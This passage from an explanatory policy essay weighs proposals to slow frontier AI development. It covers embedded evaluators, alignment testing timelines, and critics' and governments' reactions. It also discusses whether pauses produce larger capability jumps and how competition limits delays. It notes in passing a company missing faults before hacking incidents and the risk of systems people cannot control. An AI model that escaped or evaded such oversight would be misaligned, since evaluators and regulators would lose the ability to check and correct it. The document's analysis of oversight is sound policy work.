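In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them. Developers would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators, the 60-to-90-day wait, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

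Some critics think this is too little. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the principles but complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such AI safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't.

Others think it is too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for holding the regulators accountable. He also says that regulating laboratories that have many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the outcome, having raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the second essay. That is a good reason to have someone else design the rules, but it has no bearing on whether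 testing is keeping up.

The biggest obstacle is that the two most important governments have shown little interest. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto describes President Trump's response to the September essay as a refusal and quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both countries have since agreed to talk about AI safety, but neither has agreed to slow down.

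### Checking faster, with evaluators inside the company

Even if nobody will slow down, developers can try to make alignment testing faster. AI systems already do part of the testing, but outside testers also lose time waiting for access to models. If Apollo Research's staff had been working inside Anthropic while it trained Claude Opus 4.6, they could have started weeks earlier on the experiments they later had no time for.

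The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He cites banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

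Embedded evaluators could shorten the earlier 70-day sequence of two 28-day tests and a repair. If half of each test is preparation that they can do while the model is still training, the sequence takes 42 days. That is less than the 63 days that a five-point buffer lasts at Anthropic's recent pace.

Six METR researchers have had close to employee-level access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access soon after Amodei did. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external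 auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding.

Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but thinks the companies have already fallen short of their promise. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and in his view they have found full access too expensive and inconvenient. He also doubts that tests and audits will constrain them. The Belfer Center's finding that companies seldom document a response to serious adverse results supports this doubt, since getting a result two weeks earlier helps only if the company acts on it.

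Six people are also few for a company that trains models as often as Anthropic does.

### Keeping the present pace

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can hold back a model when it finds a problem with it, and nobody has to delay a model that is ready.

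Delay also harms people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks a modest delay could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

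Zuckerberg's approach works only if a company discovers faults in time, which Anthropic failed to do before its hacking incidents. Case-by-case delays also depend on executives giving up revenue while competitors carry on. The argument about winning also has a weakness, because a country gains little by being first to build a system it can't control.

The US administration has been more willing to interfere with releases than its rhetoric suggests. According to Fortune, before the open letter appeared, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full launch and restrict access by tiers. These interventions concerned the models' capabilities rather than their alignment, but they show that the government can quickly change when models are released.

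Punto Informatico thinks that a law has a better chance in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, although Trump could veto it.

### Whether pauses store up larger jumps

Some opponents of pauses argue that a pause makes the next jump in capability bigger. While a company isn't training large models, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. Once training resumes, the company can use all the new chips and methods in a single model. On this view, a pause replaces several moderate steps with one large one, and the company loses the chance to learn from the models in between.

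Anthropic's current delay is a partial example. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

Anthropic's illustrative growth rates for effective compute give a rough upper limit on the effect. Suppose all progress continues during a six-week delay but none of it is used until the delay ends. Effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.3 during the delay at 9-fold annual growth, and by a factor of 1.7 at 81-fold growth. A planned threefold step would become almost fourfold at the slower rate and fivefold at the faster one. If the developer's evidence covers a fourfold increase, the delay makes no practical difference at the slower rate but invalidates the evidence at the faster one.

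However, the developer can take the stored progress in several steps by saving checkpoints and stopping to test at each, as in the step-size example. Four checks spread across a 16-fold gain take 136 days whether or not a pause came first. Rules that limit step size or require evidence at set capability levels would therefore prevent the large jump, but a rule that only stops training until a certain date would not. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in the first way, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed.

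Some progress does not accumulate during a pause. Researchers learn some things only from large training runs, and sales of new models help pay for chips. If AI has caused most of the recent acceleration, as METR guesses it has at Anthropic, holding back the newest models also slows the discovery of better methods. If researchers spend the pause improving their tests, they may be better prepared for a somewhat larger jump in capabilities than they would have been for the original one.

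The objection is strongest against pauses that stop only public release, such as the one Musk suggested. Training continues during such a pause, so nearly all the progress accumulates and then reaches people outside the company all at once. The objection is also strong when several competitors expect to restart on the same day, because each then has a reason to take the biggest step it can.

### How much delay competitors allow

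Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Altman seems to see it similarly. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, citing Bloomberg, reports that he told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate.

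A developer's lead limits how long it can wait without falling behind. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the step-size example, running four checks instead of one adds the same six weeks, or 42 days. A company three months ahead could wait that long twice and have about a week of its lead left. A 90-day wait would use up the whole lead, which helps to explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and wants a law for the rest.

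Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six months is longer than the 136 days that four checks take, so the immediate limit on testing time comes from competition with other American companies. A domestic law could remove that limit without Beijing's agreement, and AI Futures Project suggests it may be good to start with domestic action. Mowshowitz also thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei suggests.

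If Chinese developers never slowed down, however, each delay would shorten the lead. A second 16-fold gain with four more checks would bring the total delay to 272 days, more than the lower estimate of the lead. Amodei therefore wants to combine pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. These steps would lengthen the lead and allow more time for checking, but they would also make Chinese cooperation less likely.

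Companies sometimes copy a rival's caution. Amodei says other companies become much more interested in a safety practice when new recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Altman's quick promise to accept embedded evaluators fits this account. Amodei concedes that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Competitors have been slower to copy the delays. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, about one every 11 days. The models may well be closely related, in which case one review could cover much of what needs checking in all four. The last came out twelve days before Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back its own new models.
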